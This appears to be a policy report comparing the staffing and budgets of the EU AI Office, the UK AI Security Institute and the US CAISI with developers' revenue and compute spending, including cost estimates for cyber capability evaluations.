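Early plans put the size of the Office at either 100 or 140 people. *Why work at the EU AI Office?*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the larger figure, made up of 60 existing Commission staff and 80 posts still to fill. Those 80 are probably the same external staff as in the Commission's plan for 100. Of its existing staff, the Commission counted only the 20 officials it would assign to the new work under the AI Act, while the figure of 140 seems to cover everyone in the Office, including people whose jobs had little to do with the Act.

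The European Commission's website lists six units in the AI Office. Only two of them, "Regulation and Compliance" (unit A.2 in Commission documents) and "AI Safety" (A.3), mainly enforce the AI Act. The other four work on research and robotics, innovation policy, AI for social good, and health.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, counted around 85 staff at the AI Office in December 2024, of whom only about 30 were working on the Act (Voss 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*). By autumn 2025 the total had passed 125, and Transformer reported plans to recruit another 35 people by the end of that year.

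The Office seems to have missed its target of 160 staff. In a parliamentary reply the following year, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, put the total at "more than 140". Over 40 worked in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. By summer the compliance and safety units together had 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

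| Date | Whole Office | Staff enforcing the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | – |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 | Over 40 in the safety unit alone |
| Summer 2026 | – | 71 in the compliance and safety units |

The number of people enforcing the Act therefore more than doubled in about a year and a half, though Voss may have counted somewhat differently from the Commission. If the safety unit has a little over 40 people, the compliance unit has about 30. Together, the two units make up roughly half of the Office. A comparison of all 140 staff with those of the UK AI Security Institute would include people who fund robotics research.

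### The 53, the 38 and the 40

The AI Office will probably gain about 40 more people, although three further figures on its future growth appear to total 131.

| Figure | When it appeared | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | November 2025 | Full-time posts needed for new tasks under the Digital Omnibus |
| 38 | 31 July 2026 | Additional people for the Office |
| About 40 | Summer 2026 | Contract jobs in the compliance and safety units during 2027 |

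The 53 posts come from the Omnibus proposal, which has since become law. Under that law, the Office supervises AI products built on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both, and AI that forms part of very large online platforms or search engines. The Commission estimated this work would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff. It expected to cover 15 of the posts with people it already employed, so only 38 would be new, but the specialist news service MLex reported a plan to hire "an additional 53 staff" in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*.

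The Commission planned to reassign those 15 people from other work. Five officials and about five contract agents would bring legal and procedural skills. Three more contract agents would set up a "sandbox", in which companies can test AI products under a regulator's supervision, and two people would manage computer systems. In the same document, the Commission said the Office's staff were already fully occupied with putting the AI Act into effect, so moving 15 people would leave gaps elsewhere unless some of that work was ending.

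The 38 people announced as enforcement began are almost certainly the 38 new posts in the Omnibus. In *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, McNeil (2026) wrote that the Office was expanding by "an additional 38 people" who would monitor AI companies. McNeil did not connect them with the Omnibus, but the number is the same and the amended law had just given the Office products from more companies to supervise.

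The roughly 40 contract jobs, for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, appear in the European Commission's recruitment notice *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). They are probably mostly the same posts as the new Omnibus ones. The Commission had planned to fill the Omnibus posts with external staff, nearly all of them contract agents, and to ask for the money in the negotiations on the 2027 budget. The notice makes the jobs depend on those same negotiations.

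The evidence is mixed. The notice describes testing general-purpose models as well as supervising AI products, and the Omnibus plan assumed that external staff would be in place for half of 2026, before the 2027 jobs begin. Some "job opportunities" may also be to replace people who have left. If the 38 and the 40 are the same posts, and all of them are additions, the two units will grow from 71 people to about 110 by the end of 2027. If they are separate, the total could approach 150, but the lower figure is the safer assumption.

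Even the lower figure depended on money that the Commission did not yet have. In the notice, the Commission reserved the right to postpone or stop recruitment depending on the 2027 budget and the 2028–2034 long-term budget, so a candidate could pass every test and still not be hired.

The Commission estimated that the Omnibus tasks would cost €4.1 million in 2026 and €7.7 million in 2027, including the reassigned staff, and about €8.2 million a year after that. It planned to take the additional money for 2027 from the part of Digital Europe that supports artificial intelligence, so hiring more people to supervise AI companies would leave a little less for the EU's own AI projects. Governments had raised much the same concern in 2024.

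The 38 new posts also came with new work. The Commission wrote that existing staff levels were "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision", which implies that it thought them adequate for the Office's existing tasks. It expected some savings from having the same people examine a company's model and the products built on it. But by the Commission's reasoning, the new posts were for handling more products, so they would do little to satisfy critics who thought the Office had too few people to supervise the models themselves.

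### Why posts are hard to fill

The Office has also struggled to fill the posts it has. Job advertisements in 2025 listed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who had helped lead work on the AI Act, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. Technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year.

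The UK AI Security Institute faces the same competition for staff but has had more freedom to respond, because it can pay above normal civil service rates. The Commission uses fixed pay scales, and András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that these leave little room to attract people from private companies. A bigger budget would let the Office hire more people, but not pay them above those scales.

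Candidates for the 2027 jobs must register in an EU recruitment database and separately tell DG CONNECT that they are interested, both by 8 September 2026. When a vacancy arises, the department looks through the list of candidates and may invite promising ones to a computer-based multiple-choice test or an interview. Passing the test does not guarantee a job offer. Because vacancies will arise throughout 2027, some candidates could wait more than a year.

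Earlier hiring rounds were also slow. The Office advertised for technology specialists in March 2024 and was still recruiting from that call nine months later, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works to reduce risks from powerful technologies, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

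Senior posts took even longer to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser, who was meant to guide model testing, closed in December 2024. In autumn 2025 that post was still vacant, and so was the post of head of the safety unit. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office had therefore built much of its testing team without a permanent scientific lead.

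The terms are not very attractive to someone with a secure job. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026) describes a 2026 vacancy for a lawyer in the compliance unit. The job came with a one-year contract, and the first nine months were probation. The Commission may renew the contract for up to six years in total. A contract agent who joined at the beginning of 2025 would have to leave that role by the end of 2030, and the office would lose what they had learned about supervising frontier models.

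Nationality and language rules shrink the pool of applicants further. Staff must be citizens of an EU country, whereas the UK institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Staff must also know two of the EU's official languages, one of them thoroughly, so an Irish engineer who speaks only English would not qualify.

There is also pressure to balance nationalities within the EU, though the formal rule is mild. When the Commission advertised the lawyer's post, it encouraged applications from 14 countries that were under-represented among its staff, including Germany, Poland and Sweden, but it reserved no posts for them and promised to recruit on merit. Baneth thought balance was much more likely to be an unspoken political wish than a fixed requirement. Managers can still lose time over such a wish, particularly in a team of only a few dozen people, where one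 appointment visibly changes the mix.

Siddhi Pal, who studies AI policy at the European think tank Interface, considered the shortage of European specialists a more basic problem. Faster hiring procedures would not help much with this, because many of the specialists in demand move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris, which have more AI companies and laboratories than Brussels.

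At least two people left the AI Office for the UK institute in 2025, Transformer reported, citing their public LinkedIn posts. Two departures matter more than they would in a large organisation. The Office had found 27 technology specialists in its first two recruitment rounds, so if both leavers came from that group, it had lost 7 percent of them. The Office has also recruited from the UK institute, which Friederike Grosse-Holz left to join its safety unit. Simon Möller came from Google, and the unit's first member, Jan Brauner, had worked at Oxford and RAND. The Office can attract very good people, perhaps because no other regulator has comparable legal powers over AI companies.

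### How many people would be enough

Voss wanted the compliance and safety units to have more than 200 staff by the end of 2025. In the summer of 2026 they had 71, just over a third of that. If they grew to 110, they would have only a little over half.

He argued, in part, that the Office had too few people for its broad job. Its staff needed to understand every type of systemic risk, follow the market, know the law and keep pace with the technology. He also complained that the Commission had promised 80 extra people for the AI Act but seemed to have spread them across the Office, where some worked on international coordination or uses of AI for social good.

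Voss based the figure of 200 on the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Virkkunen had promised that this team would reach 200 people by the end of 2025, and Voss wanted equal ambition for AI. He also pointed to Britain's institute, which had over 150 staff and no AI law to enforce.

These comparisons make a good case for a larger Office but a weaker one for exactly 200. British evaluators do much of their testing themselves, whereas the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, so the Office can spend some of its time checking developers' work. But the Office also needs lawyers and case handlers, which the British institute does not. Neither Voss nor the Commission offered an estimate based on the number of models the Office expects to supervise and the time each one takes, which would be more convincing.

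According to Christoph, the policy group Pour Demain has since found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead and recommended at least 160 people by 2030. That is fewer people than Voss wanted, with a deadline five years later, but Pour Demain counted only those who supervise general-purpose models. The two units in Voss's figure also deal with banned uses of AI and with high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. If those tasks took 40 people or more, the two staffing demands would be roughly equal.

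Either target would be cheap to fund. Growing from 71 people to 200 would cost about €13 million a year if all 129 new hires were external staff at the Omnibus rate. The obstacles are the Commission's limits on staff numbers and the difficulty of recruiting.

The Commission has not accepted either target. The closest it has come to replying is Virkkunen's answer to Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP who had asked, after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. She gave the staff numbers and cited support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the powers the Office would gain in August, when developers could no longer refuse requests for information. These advantages help the Office get access to a model, but it still needs people to test it.

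CFG doubted that a regulator with such a wide remit could also do the work of an AI safety institute, and noted that the Office still had no chief scientist more than 100 days after its launch. It suggested that the Office might do better to concentrate on enforcement and leave risk assessment to a new scientific body, perhaps a "CERN for AI" modelled on the physics laboratory near Geneva. A separate laboratory might avoid some of the Commission's hiring rules, but it would take years to build, and the Office would still need enough expertise of its own to judge the laboratory's findings and defend them in court.

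### Borrowing and buying expertise

For about its first year, the Office relied on outsiders for much of its technical work. Thirteen independent academics led the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose models, with more than 1,000 participants. By March 2025 the Office had not carried out any technical evaluations, while the UK institute had evaluated 16 models, according to *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025).

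The AI Office's main formal source of outside help is now the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that first met shortly before enforcement began. By appointing panel members as evaluators, the Office can use specialists who would not take a junior post in Brussels, and it can choose different expertise for each case, such as a biologist or a security researcher.

However, 60 experts would be far less useful to the Office than 60 employees. The panel also advises national authorities, and its members have their own careers. The Act requires them to be independent of AI providers, which rules out many of the people who know the latest models best. The Office would also have to prepare each case, arrange secure access and turn an expert's findings into evidence that would survive a legal challenge.

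ENISA also supports DG CONNECT on cybersecurity. Anthropic offered the agency access to Mythos before the AI Office had the power to demand it. This support should be useful for judging a model's hacking ability, but it won't help much with biological weapons or models that try to escape human control.

The Office can also pay contractors. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts to provide technical assistance on AI safety. A contractor sets its own salaries, so the Office can use a contract to avoid the Commission's pay scales and hiring delays. The Office may also get a finished set of tests sooner than a new employee could build one.

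Outside contracts still take technical staff away from their own evaluations, because they have to write the specification, choose between bids and notice when a test is badly designed. The Commission seems to have expected this, since it listed procurement and contract management among the tasks for the operations specialists it wants in 2027. Companies that build good evaluations may also sell them to developers, so the Office has to check whether a contractor has an interest in the result.

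The Omnibus plan budgeted little for outside work. It set aside €500,000 in each of 2026 and 2027 from Digital Europe's operational funds, which can pay for studies and contracts. This would cover about five external employees for a year. The Commission mainly planned to use its own staff, at least for the new tasks.

Cooperation with Britain could save both sides money. Thurnherr and colleagues suggested that the EU AI Office and the UK institute share tools, evaluate models together after release and recognise each other's results. The main difficulty is confidentiality. Developers show the UK institute unreleased models voluntarily, and they might show it less if the findings could reach a regulator with the power to fine them. The brief therefore recommended that the two bodies work separately on tests that need sensitive information or special access to a model, though these are often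 the most expensive to repeat.

### Charging developers for supervision

The EU already has a way to pay for supervision without taking money from other programmes. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission charges very large online platforms and search engines an annual fee. It estimates what their supervision will cost, then divides the sum among the services according to their average number of monthly users in the EU. No company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income from the previous year.

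Meta and TikTok challenged the first of these fees. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on procedural grounds, but did not reject the principle of charging the companies. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. It should have used a delegated act, a general rule that the Parliament and the Council can block. The court kept the fees in force for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

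The AI Act contains no such fee, and the Commission did not propose one in the Omnibus, even though it was asking for 38 new posts. The form it used to set out its staffing needs has a column for posts funded by fees, which it left empty. The Commission did propose charging companies that apply to have certain high-risk AI products tested before sale, but that charge would pay for the testing and would not support the general supervision of models.

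A fee modelled on the one in the Digital Services Act, capped at 0.05% of a company's net income, could raise the €7.7 million that the Omnibus tasks would cost in 2027. The companies paying it would need a combined net income of about €15.4 billion (€7.7 million ÷ 0.0005). Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $100 billion in 2024, so its maximum fee alone would have been around $50 million.

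But the formula suits AI developers badly. A company that makes a loss has no net income, so it would owe nothing however powerful its models were, and profitable rivals would have to make up the difference. Users would also be hard to count, because many people use a model through another company's product, and a developer that lets anyone download its model may not know how many users it has. It might be fairer to base the fee on AI revenue or on the number of models that need close supervision. Companies such as Google could also object that they already pay a fee for their platforms.

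The main advantage of a fee is that the Office could grow with the industry. The Office now competes for money with the AI projects that Digital Europe was set up to support, and its staff plans become uncertain every time the EU negotiates a budget. The Commission would need to set the fee by a fixed rule, so that no developer could reduce its bill by threatening to withdraw cooperation. To get the full benefit, it would also have to change how it recruits, because fee income alone would not speed up hiring or allow the Office to hire a British evaluator.

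## The three budgets beside each other and beside developers' spending

UK AISI has by far the largest budget of the three, at about $80 million a year. CAISI may receive up to $10 million. The two EU AI Office units that enforce the AI Act probably cost about the same as CAISI, but that is an estimate from staff numbers, because the EU budget has no line for them.

| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office (two enforcement units) |
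|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2026 to March 2027 | October 2025 to September 2026 | 2026 |
| Money for the year | £60 million | Up to $10 million | About €8.4 million (estimate) |
| In dollars | $80 million | $10 million | $9.5 million |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff, plus others | Perhaps 25 to 50 (assumption) | 71 |
| Money per head | Up to $800,000 per technical employee | $200,000 to $400,000 | $134,000 |
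| Left out | Supercomputer time, departmental overheads, the £120 million announced in October | NIST's shared services, experts on loan, other agencies' classified tests | Computing, outside contracts, the scientific panel, Commission overheads |

The table converts pounds at $1.33, an assumed round rate, and euros at $1.13, roughly the rate used in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (Kitson, 2026) to convert $17 billion to €15.1 billion on 3 November. Market rates work well for things that all three bodies buy at world prices, such as computing power, but less well for salaries. Technical staff usually earn less in London than in the United States, so £60 million probably pays for more evaluators in Britain than $80 million would in the United States.

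The European figure starts from the Commission's early plan for 80 external staff and 20 officials, who would cost an average of about €119,000 per person at the rates in the Digital Omnibus. Multiplying that average by the 71 people in the compliance and safety units gives €8.4 million. The total would be €7.2 million if all 71 were external staff and €13.3 million if all were officials. At the same average, the whole Office of about 140 people would cost about €17 million.

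The British amount per head is about six times the European one, mainly because the two measure different things. The European figure covers the cost of employing people and almost nothing else. The British figure divides the institute's entire budget, including grants to universities and payments to contractors, by its technical staff alone, so the ratio is not a comparison of salaries.

### Checking the one-eighth figure

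The Associated Press reported, in the article carried by ABC News, that CAISI's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. That is correct for the original British allocation of £60 million, which is about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound. The ratio rounds to eight at any exchange rate between $1.25 and $1.41, and sterling stayed within that range for most of 2024 and 2025.

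The comparison was slightly out of date when it appeared on 8 November, because the British government had announced another £120 million for the institute two weeks earlier. Depending on when that money arrives, the institute could have £90 million or £100 million a year, and CAISI's ceiling would be about one-twelfth or one-thirteenth of that.

The American figure could also change. Gates and Szakal gave CAISI's base as $11.0 million, which would make the current ratio of American to British funding about one to seven. The president's request of $28.0 million for 2027, the most generous proposal before Congress, would give CAISI a little over a third of Britain's £60 million, or about a fifth of £100 million.

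However, the gap in testing is probably smaller than the gap in money, because some of the British budget pays for outside research and CAISI gets help that its $10 million does not cover. If £20 million of the British money goes on grants and CAISI receives $5 million worth of services and borrowed expertise, the British institute has about $53 million for its own work and CAISI has the equivalent of $15 million, a ratio between three and four to one. Both adjustments are guesses, but they show how much the ratio depends on what each budget covers.

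Neither figure covers all of its government's testing. In the United States, the National Security Agency leads work on classified cyber tests, and Britain is setting up separate bodies for AI incidents and critical infrastructure. A full comparison would have to include these budgets, some of which are secret.

The size of a country's economy makes little difference to what a test should cost. Testing a model's knowledge of nerve agents, for example, costs much the same in Britain and the United States. National income is a better guide to what a government could afford, and on that measure the American budget looks even smaller. The American economy is roughly eight times the size of Britain's, so relative to national income Britain spends more than 60 times as much on its institute as the United States spends on CAISI.

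Comparing the budgets with each country's other spending on measurement shows more about priorities. DSIT planned to spend £131 million in 2026–27 on the National Measurement System, which pays for the laboratories that maintain Britain's standards for quantities such as time and mass. UK AISI's budget was 46 percent of that. CAISI's $10 million is about 1 percent of the $843.9 million that NIST received for its own research, although NIST's research covers more subjects than the British programme. NIST's 2027 request includes $5.5 million for modernising lifts and $5.5 million for emergency repairs, which together equal the $11.0 million base budget for CAISI that it wanted to increase.

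### Anthropic's revenue

Developers' spending is harder to establish, because the testing that Google and Microsoft do is a small part of their business. Anthropic sells little except AI, and it has had to publish its finances because it plans to list its shares. The latest figures are in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator on 2 November.

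Anthropic's revenue for July to September was $16,956 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about $7.7 million an hour over the quarter's 2,208 hours. In the same quarter a year earlier, its revenue was $1,382 million, or about $0.6 million an hour.

| Public budget for a year | In dollars | Time Anthropic took to earn as much, third quarter of 2026 | At the rate of a year earlier |
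|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, at its ceiling | $10 million | 78 minutes | 16 hours |
| EU AI Office, two units | $9.5 million | 74 minutes | 15 hours |
| UK AISI | $80 million | 10.4 hours | 5.3 days |

The three budgets together come to just under $100 million, which Anthropic earned in 13 hours. The last two columns differ by a factor of 12 because the company grew, while CAISI's ceiling did not change.

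Anthropic's revenue does not show how much money it could spare. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion in the quarter, from $10.6 billion in the previous one, and that it made an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares. The accounts for the quarter are unaudited.

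However, the company had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including an unused credit line. Its $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations was about 25 times UK AISI's budget for the year.

### Computing costs and commitments

Computing is Anthropic's biggest expense. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on compute (computing power) and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. That is more than the $8.945 billion that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reported for the whole first half of the year. The money goes partly to training new models and partly to answering customers' questions.

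Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. The £65 million a year that a British minister mentioned that November was worth about $87 million at the table's exchange rate, or a fifth of Anthropic's figure. By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, and UK AISI's £60 million equalled 0.2 percent of that. The British budget had fallen only slightly, so nearly all of the hundredfold drop in the ratio came from the growth in Anthropic's spending.

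The filing's most quoted figure, $895.4 billion in commitments, can easily mislead because it covers almost two decades. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, about $447.5 billion in the period to the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. About $213.8 billion is for arrangements that Anthropic can end or that will start only if certain conditions are met. But the company expects to pay another $150–175 billion under contracts with no fixed dollar amount.

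UK AISI could receive £360 million (about $480 million) by March 2030. Anthropic's spending commitments for roughly the same period are more than 900 times as large. Some of Anthropic's contracts are also firmer than the institute's funding, because they require the company to pay for computing capacity even if it does not use it, whereas British ministers can revise the institute's allocation in any year.

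The largest technology companies spend even more. In October, Fortune reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is about $740 billion, or $84 million an hour. At that rate, the four companies would spend UK AISI's annual budget in just under an hour and CAISI's in seven minutes.

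These plans overlap with Anthropic's costs, so adding the two would count some spending twice. For example, Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business, and Alphabet builds data centres partly to serve such customers. Capital spending also includes projects unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

### Why these ratios mislead

Most of the companies' money pays for chips, buildings and electricity to train models and run them for customers, neither of which a public evaluator needs to do. Testing a model costs far less than training it, and the cost does not rise with the number of customers. If twice as many people used Claude next year, Anthropic would need much more computing capacity, but CAISI could run the same tests on the same model for the same price.

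Developers also cover part of the cost of public testing, for instance when they run the model on their own computers. A small public budget can therefore support more testing than if CAISI or UK AISI had to buy everything at market prices.

No ratio of testing budget to industry revenue is known to be safe. A budget of 0.01 percent of revenue might be ample if there were three important models a year and good tests for all of them, but 1 percent could be inadequate if nobody knew how to test for the most serious risks.

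The ratios are still useful for judging whether more testing is affordable. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million, 60 times CAISI's annual budget ceiling. A government could charge developers for evaluations and raise far more than it now spends without much effect on the developers' finances.

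These figures also help explain why public bodies struggle to compete with developers for computing power as well as staff. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. A testing body that rents computers on annual budgets would probably pay similar short-term prices and, unlike Anthropic, be unable to avoid them by signing a long contract. UK AISI partly avoids this problem by using national supercomputers.

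The trend matters too, because more spending on compute usually means more models, longer training and more capable systems, all of which add to evaluators' work. According to Rijo, Anthropic also warned in its November filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. If AI speeds up research that much, evaluators could face new models more often, but they could also use AI to write and run their tests, which would offset some of the extra work.

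### What developers spend on safety

The best comparison would be with what developers spend on their own evaluation teams. It would show how much a company that knows its models well thinks it worth spending to find their dangers. Company accounts are little help, because they usually group costs under broad headings such as research or sales, and accounting rules don't require a separate line for safety.

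Anthropic estimated in a September analysis that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). By the same estimate, research and development carried out by AI used about 12 percent.

The dollar value of the 6 percent depends on how much of Anthropic's compute goes to research and development rather than to serving customers. If the share is half, research and development uses about $20 billion of compute a year at the third-quarter rate, and safety work uses $1.2 billion of that, which is 15 times UK AISI's whole budget and 120 times CAISI's. If the share is a quarter, safety work still uses $600 million.

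The conclusion that Anthropic spends more than the public bodies does not depend much on this assumption. If research and development took 3.3 percent of the total, safety work would use $80 million of compute a year, the same as UK AISI's entire budget (80 ÷ 0.06 ÷ 40,000 = 0.033). The real share is almost certainly higher, since Anthropic trains some of the world's most capable models. Salaries for its safety staff would add to this spending.

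The estimate for Anthropic covers "safety work", which could include research into how models work, training methods that make them behave better, and filters that stop misuse, as well as tests for dangerous capabilities. A public evaluator only has to check the safeguards that a developer has to build. The estimate therefore doesn't show that Anthropic spends 15 times as much as Britain on evaluations. It also covers a single week, which may not have been typical, and Anthropic decided what to count.

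Even so, the estimate is more informative than a company's general statement that it takes safety seriously. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, along with how much research AI does and how well people oversee AI agents. If Anthropic published the figure every quarter with a fixed definition, outsiders could see whether its safety work was keeping pace with the rest of its research. They could also compare developers if others used the same definition.

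A promise about future compute is weaker evidence. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much more intelligent than people. It dissolved the team responsible less than a year later. The pledge also excluded compute secured later, so it would have become a small share of the company's total as that total grew.

To compare evaluation budgets, outsiders would need to know at least how many people at each developer test models for dangerous capabilities, how much compute they use and how much the developer pays outside testers. These payments may become more important. Anthropic plans to host independent evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents. If Anthropic pays for this, much independent testing could happen at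 no cost to taxpayers, but the evaluators would depend on the company for their income. If public bodies send their own staff, the evaluators will be more independent, but the cost will fall on budgets that are already small.

A public tester can give an independent opinion on a company's models, which the company cannot do itself, however much it spends on safety. The tester's team can be much smaller than the company's, but it has to be large enough to notice when the company's own tests are wrong.

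### Comparison with nuclear regulation

The Associated Press contrasted AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Nuclear power offers clearer numbers for comparison because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) alone oversees the whole civilian industry.

Congress gave the NRC about $944 million for fiscal year 2024. American reactors generated about 782 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity that year, according to the Energy Information Administration. At an assumed wholesale price of 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity was worth about $31 billion, so the NRC's budget was about 3 percent of the industry's sales. At 6 cents, it would be 2 percent.

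At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. CAISI, which is supposed to test other companies' models as well, has $10 million, or 0.015 percent of that. A regulator with a budget equal to 3 percent of Anthropic's revenue would have about $2 billion a year.

A fixed share of developers' revenue would be a poor basis for CAISI's budget. The NRC licenses reactors, keeps inspectors at every nuclear power plant and regulates radioactive materials in hospitals and factories, while CAISI does voluntary tests and has no power to stop a release. Nuclear output also changes little from year to year, so the NRC can plan its staffing well in advance. At 3 percent of revenue, the annual budget of a regulator for Anthropic alone would have had to grow from $166 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $2 billion one year later. No government could hire that many qualified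 people so quickly.

The NRC's budget per reactor is a more useful comparison. The United States had 94 operating reactors in 2024, so the NRC had about $10 million for each one, including the cost of its other duties. CAISI's budget ceiling for testing all AI models is about the same. A reactor needs constant inspection for decades, while a language model might need only a few weeks of intensive testing. But CAISI's budget has to cover every model it examines in a year, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

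The US nuclear industry also pays for most of its own supervision. The law requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget, apart from certain excluded activities, through fees on the companies it regulates. Congress must still approve the budget, but increasing it costs taxpayers little. AI developers pay no such fees to CAISI, UK AISI or the EU AI Office.

The design of a fee would matter a great deal, as Anthropic's accounts show. The EU's Digital Services Act caps its fee at 0.05 percent of net income, so Anthropic would pay nothing under that formula because of its recent losses. If the cap were 0.05 percent of revenue, the company would owe up to about $34 million a year, which is more than three times CAISI's ceiling but less than five hours of the company's sales.

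## How funding limits what gets tested

The price of a single evaluation is a better guide to what these budgets can buy than any comparison with developers' revenue. The computing cost of testing hacking skill is still small, even relative to CAISI's budget. But it rises steeply as tasks get longer, and it doesn't cover most of the people and facilities that a good test needs.

### The bill for one test

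UK AISI has published enough about one of its cybersecurity tests for outsiders to estimate its cost. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model has to find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each model attempted every task five times, with a cap, or "token budget", of 50 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the chunks of text that models read and write, and are usually a little shorter than a word. One model could therefore use at most 17.75 billion tokens (71 × 5 × 50 million).

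Developers charge by the token, and the rate depends on the type of token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million tokens of new input, $40 per million of output and $0.20 per million for input already processed and stored in a cache. The equivalent prices on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page are $10, $50 and $1. The cached rate matters most for this kind of test because a model working through a long task rereads its history at every step, so most of the tokens it processes are repeats.

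This estimate assumes that 95 percent of the tokens come from the cache, 4 percent are new input and 1 percent are output, and it ignores any charge for storing text in the cache. The average price per million tokens is then $0.91 for Fable 5.2 (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 8 + 0.01 × 40) and $1.85 for GPT-6 Astra. If every attempt used its full budget, testing would cost about $16,000 for Fable 5.2 and $33,000 for GPT-6 Astra.

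The actual cost would probably be lower, because an attempt ends as soon as the model succeeds. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports an average of about $10 per attempt under the same cap, and a maximum below $60. At $10 each, the 355 attempts would cost $3,550. Ignoring the cache and charging every token at Fable's $8 rate would give $142,000, almost nine times the estimate above.

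These are customers' prices. Evaluators often test versions with fewer safeguards, and developers may charge them less or nothing at all.

The total cost of running the tests is the number of models multiplied by the versions per model, the tasks per version, the attempts per task, the tokens per attempt and the price per token, so doubling any one of these doubles the cost.

| Test | Tokens at most | At Fable 5.2 prices | At GPT-6 Astra prices |
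|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 71 tasks, 5 attempts, 50 million tokens each | 17.75 billion | $16,000 | $33,000 |
| Ten models, same test | 177.5 billion | $162,000 | $328,000 |
| One model, one simulated network, 10 attempts, 100 million tokens each | 1 billion | $910 | $1,850 |
| One model, 71 very long tasks, 5 attempts, 1 billion tokens each | 355 billion | $323,000 | $657,000 |
| Ten models, same very long tasks | 3.55 trillion | $3.2 million | $6.6 million |

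The set of very long tasks is hypothetical, but its token budget is realistic. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* cites a test by Epoch AI in which a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild software that would have taken an engineer weeks.

Evaluators may also need to test more than one version of each model. UK AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and a full assessment might compare a model with and without its safeguards. Testing three versions of each of ten models on the very long tasks would cost $9.7 million to $19.7 million. That is at least 97% of CAISI's $10 million ceiling and up to about a quarter of UK AISI's $80 million.

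Costs could reach that level quite soon. UK AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task follows a power law in the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens by about 1.6 to 2. The institute had also estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If both trends continued and prices stayed the same, the cost of testing models on the longest tasks they could manage would grow roughly 3.5 to 6 times each year.

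Falling prices will offset only some of the cost of a threefold rise in tokens. Fable 5.2 costs 20 percent less per token of new input and output than Fable 5.1 did. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models needed fewer tokens to solve tasks on four of six benchmarks.

### What a low token budget hides

A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability or because it runs out of tokens. If evaluators report only the final score, readers cannot tell which happened.

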